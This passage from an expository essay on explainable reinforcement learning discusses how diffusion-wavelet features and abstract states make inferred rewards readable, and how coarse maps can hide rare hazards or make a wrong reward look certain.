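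Akrour and colleagues judged readability themselves, by watching animations of each prototype and its action. They also tried letting the algorithm adjust the prototypes freely instead of choosing them from states the robot had visited. With an added constraint that prolonged exploration, at least one version of this approach outperformed their method on each of the four walking tasks. But some of its prototypes were impossible poses, with limbs passing through each other, and the researchers could not relate them to how the robot walked.

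### Abstract states are not quite regions

A reader can treat a scaling function as a region only when its large values are concentrated in one place, as they nearly are in the two-room example. Suppose the fitted values are 2 in both states of the first room and 6 in both states of the second. The weights on the two scaling functions are then about 3.0 and 8.4, so a reader can tell which room has the higher future cost. The two eigenfunctions give the same values with weights of 8 and −4, which represent the overall level and the difference between the rooms. The localised functions are easier to read here because each weight mostly describes one room.

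This becomes harder when many functions cover the same room, because with 17 of them no single weight gives the room's value. At coarse levels, the functions also spread out and take negative values. For a room with an obstacle, Maggioni and Mahadevan plot a level 9 function on an axis from −0.06 to 0.12, and they describe the coarsest functions as very similar to eigenfunctions. A positive weight on such a function raises the value in one part of the room and lowers it in another.

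A user can avoid these problems by ignoring the weights and looking at a map of the fitted values or costs. But a program can draw the full-resolution costs on a floor plan just as easily, and most people can read a heat map with 2,500 points. Coarse features may still help by removing noise, but in two dimensions the map is readable mostly because it is drawn on a floor plan.

### Regions without names

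A quadrotor has twelve state variables, so its state space can't be drawn as a floor plan. A region might be defined by a combination of position, tilt and rate of rotation that has no ordinary name. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this problem in work by Koul and colleagues, who reduced neural-network policies to small finite-state machines. The machines revealed some structure, such as cycles in the behaviour, but it was hard to tell what the individual states meant.

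One solution is to build the groups from features that people have already named. The method in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with large groups and splits them by features that affect how the agent acts. It records each split, so every final group is described by feature values, such as "low battery and charger nearby". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method, CAPS, which draws a graph of abstract states and writes a sentence about each one. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (2022) similarly expresses subgoals in terms of named sensor readings.

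Diffusion wavelets have no names, but a user could look at the sample where each function is largest, much as Akrour and colleagues looked at prototypes. This would show the centre of a region but not its extent. Splitting the system into independent parts also helps. For Ha and Choi's simplified quadrotor, each of the 1,444 level 4 functions is the product of two functions, one from a set of 38 for each horizontal direction. The functions in these sets depend on one position and one velocity, so a person could inspect 76 two-dimensional pictures instead of 1,444 four-dimensional functions. Working out what the products mean would still take some effort.

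### Small regions of high cost

Suppose one of the rooms has a live cable in one of its 100 samples. If that sample has a cost of 10 and the others have a cost of 0, the room's average cost is 0.1, and a map with one colour per room would show the room as safe.

Ha and Choi's extra wavelets can restore a distinction inside a room, but mainly where the demonstrator often goes. A competent demonstrator avoids the cable, so the wavelet that would reveal it may rank low. Even if the observer adds that wavelet, they may not be able to tell from the record whether the demonstrator avoided the spot or just never happened to step there. It would be more cautious to leave rarely visited places blank on the map, so that readers don't mistake a smooth colour for evidence of safety.

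### A readable reward may be the wrong one

Coarse features also make the answer look more certain than the behaviour justifies. In the 25 rooms, an observer who gives every state a separate value has 2,500 numbers to choose. At level 8 there are only 25, so the choice of features removes 99% of the dimensions before the observer sees any behaviour. If several rewards explain the behaviour equally well, this restriction may leave just one of them, even though the demonstrations give no reason to prefer it.

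Bad predictions can reveal some mistakes of this kind, because a model whose coarse values can't reproduce the agent's movements will predict new transitions badly. But good predictions can't distinguish between two rewards that imply the same behaviour. For instance, no record of the pendulum's swings can show whether the agent has the velocity cost described earlier. Features that can't represent the corresponding change in the value function would exclude this cost, and the resulting map would be simpler whether or not the agent had it.

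A map based on a wrong assumption about the system can be just as clear. In the earlier two-state example, an observer who was wrong about the passive dynamics inferred a cost difference of 1.39 between A and B when there was none. If A and B are rooms, the mistaken map clearly shows one as dark and the other as light. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent, which wants the opposite of what it pursues, has the same map with the colours swapped.

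The readability of a reward is some evidence that it is correct if we have reason to expect the true reward to be simple. We have such a reason for a robot if we know that an engineer gave it a short list of rooms to avoid. The argument is much weaker for an animal or a person, because nobody designed their preferences to fit a floor plan.

A readable reward can still help an observer find the right one if it prompts someone to provide new information. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people can teach a robot more efficiently when they can see what it has misunderstood about their goals. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) sets out an experiment on this idea, in which a robot asks people for further demonstrations. The robot either gives no context, first acts on the reward it has learned so far, or names the feature it is unsure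 about. In the 25 rooms, the observer could similarly show the demonstrator the map and ask whether the room with the cable is really safe. An honest answer would be evidence about the reward that the original trajectories did not contain.
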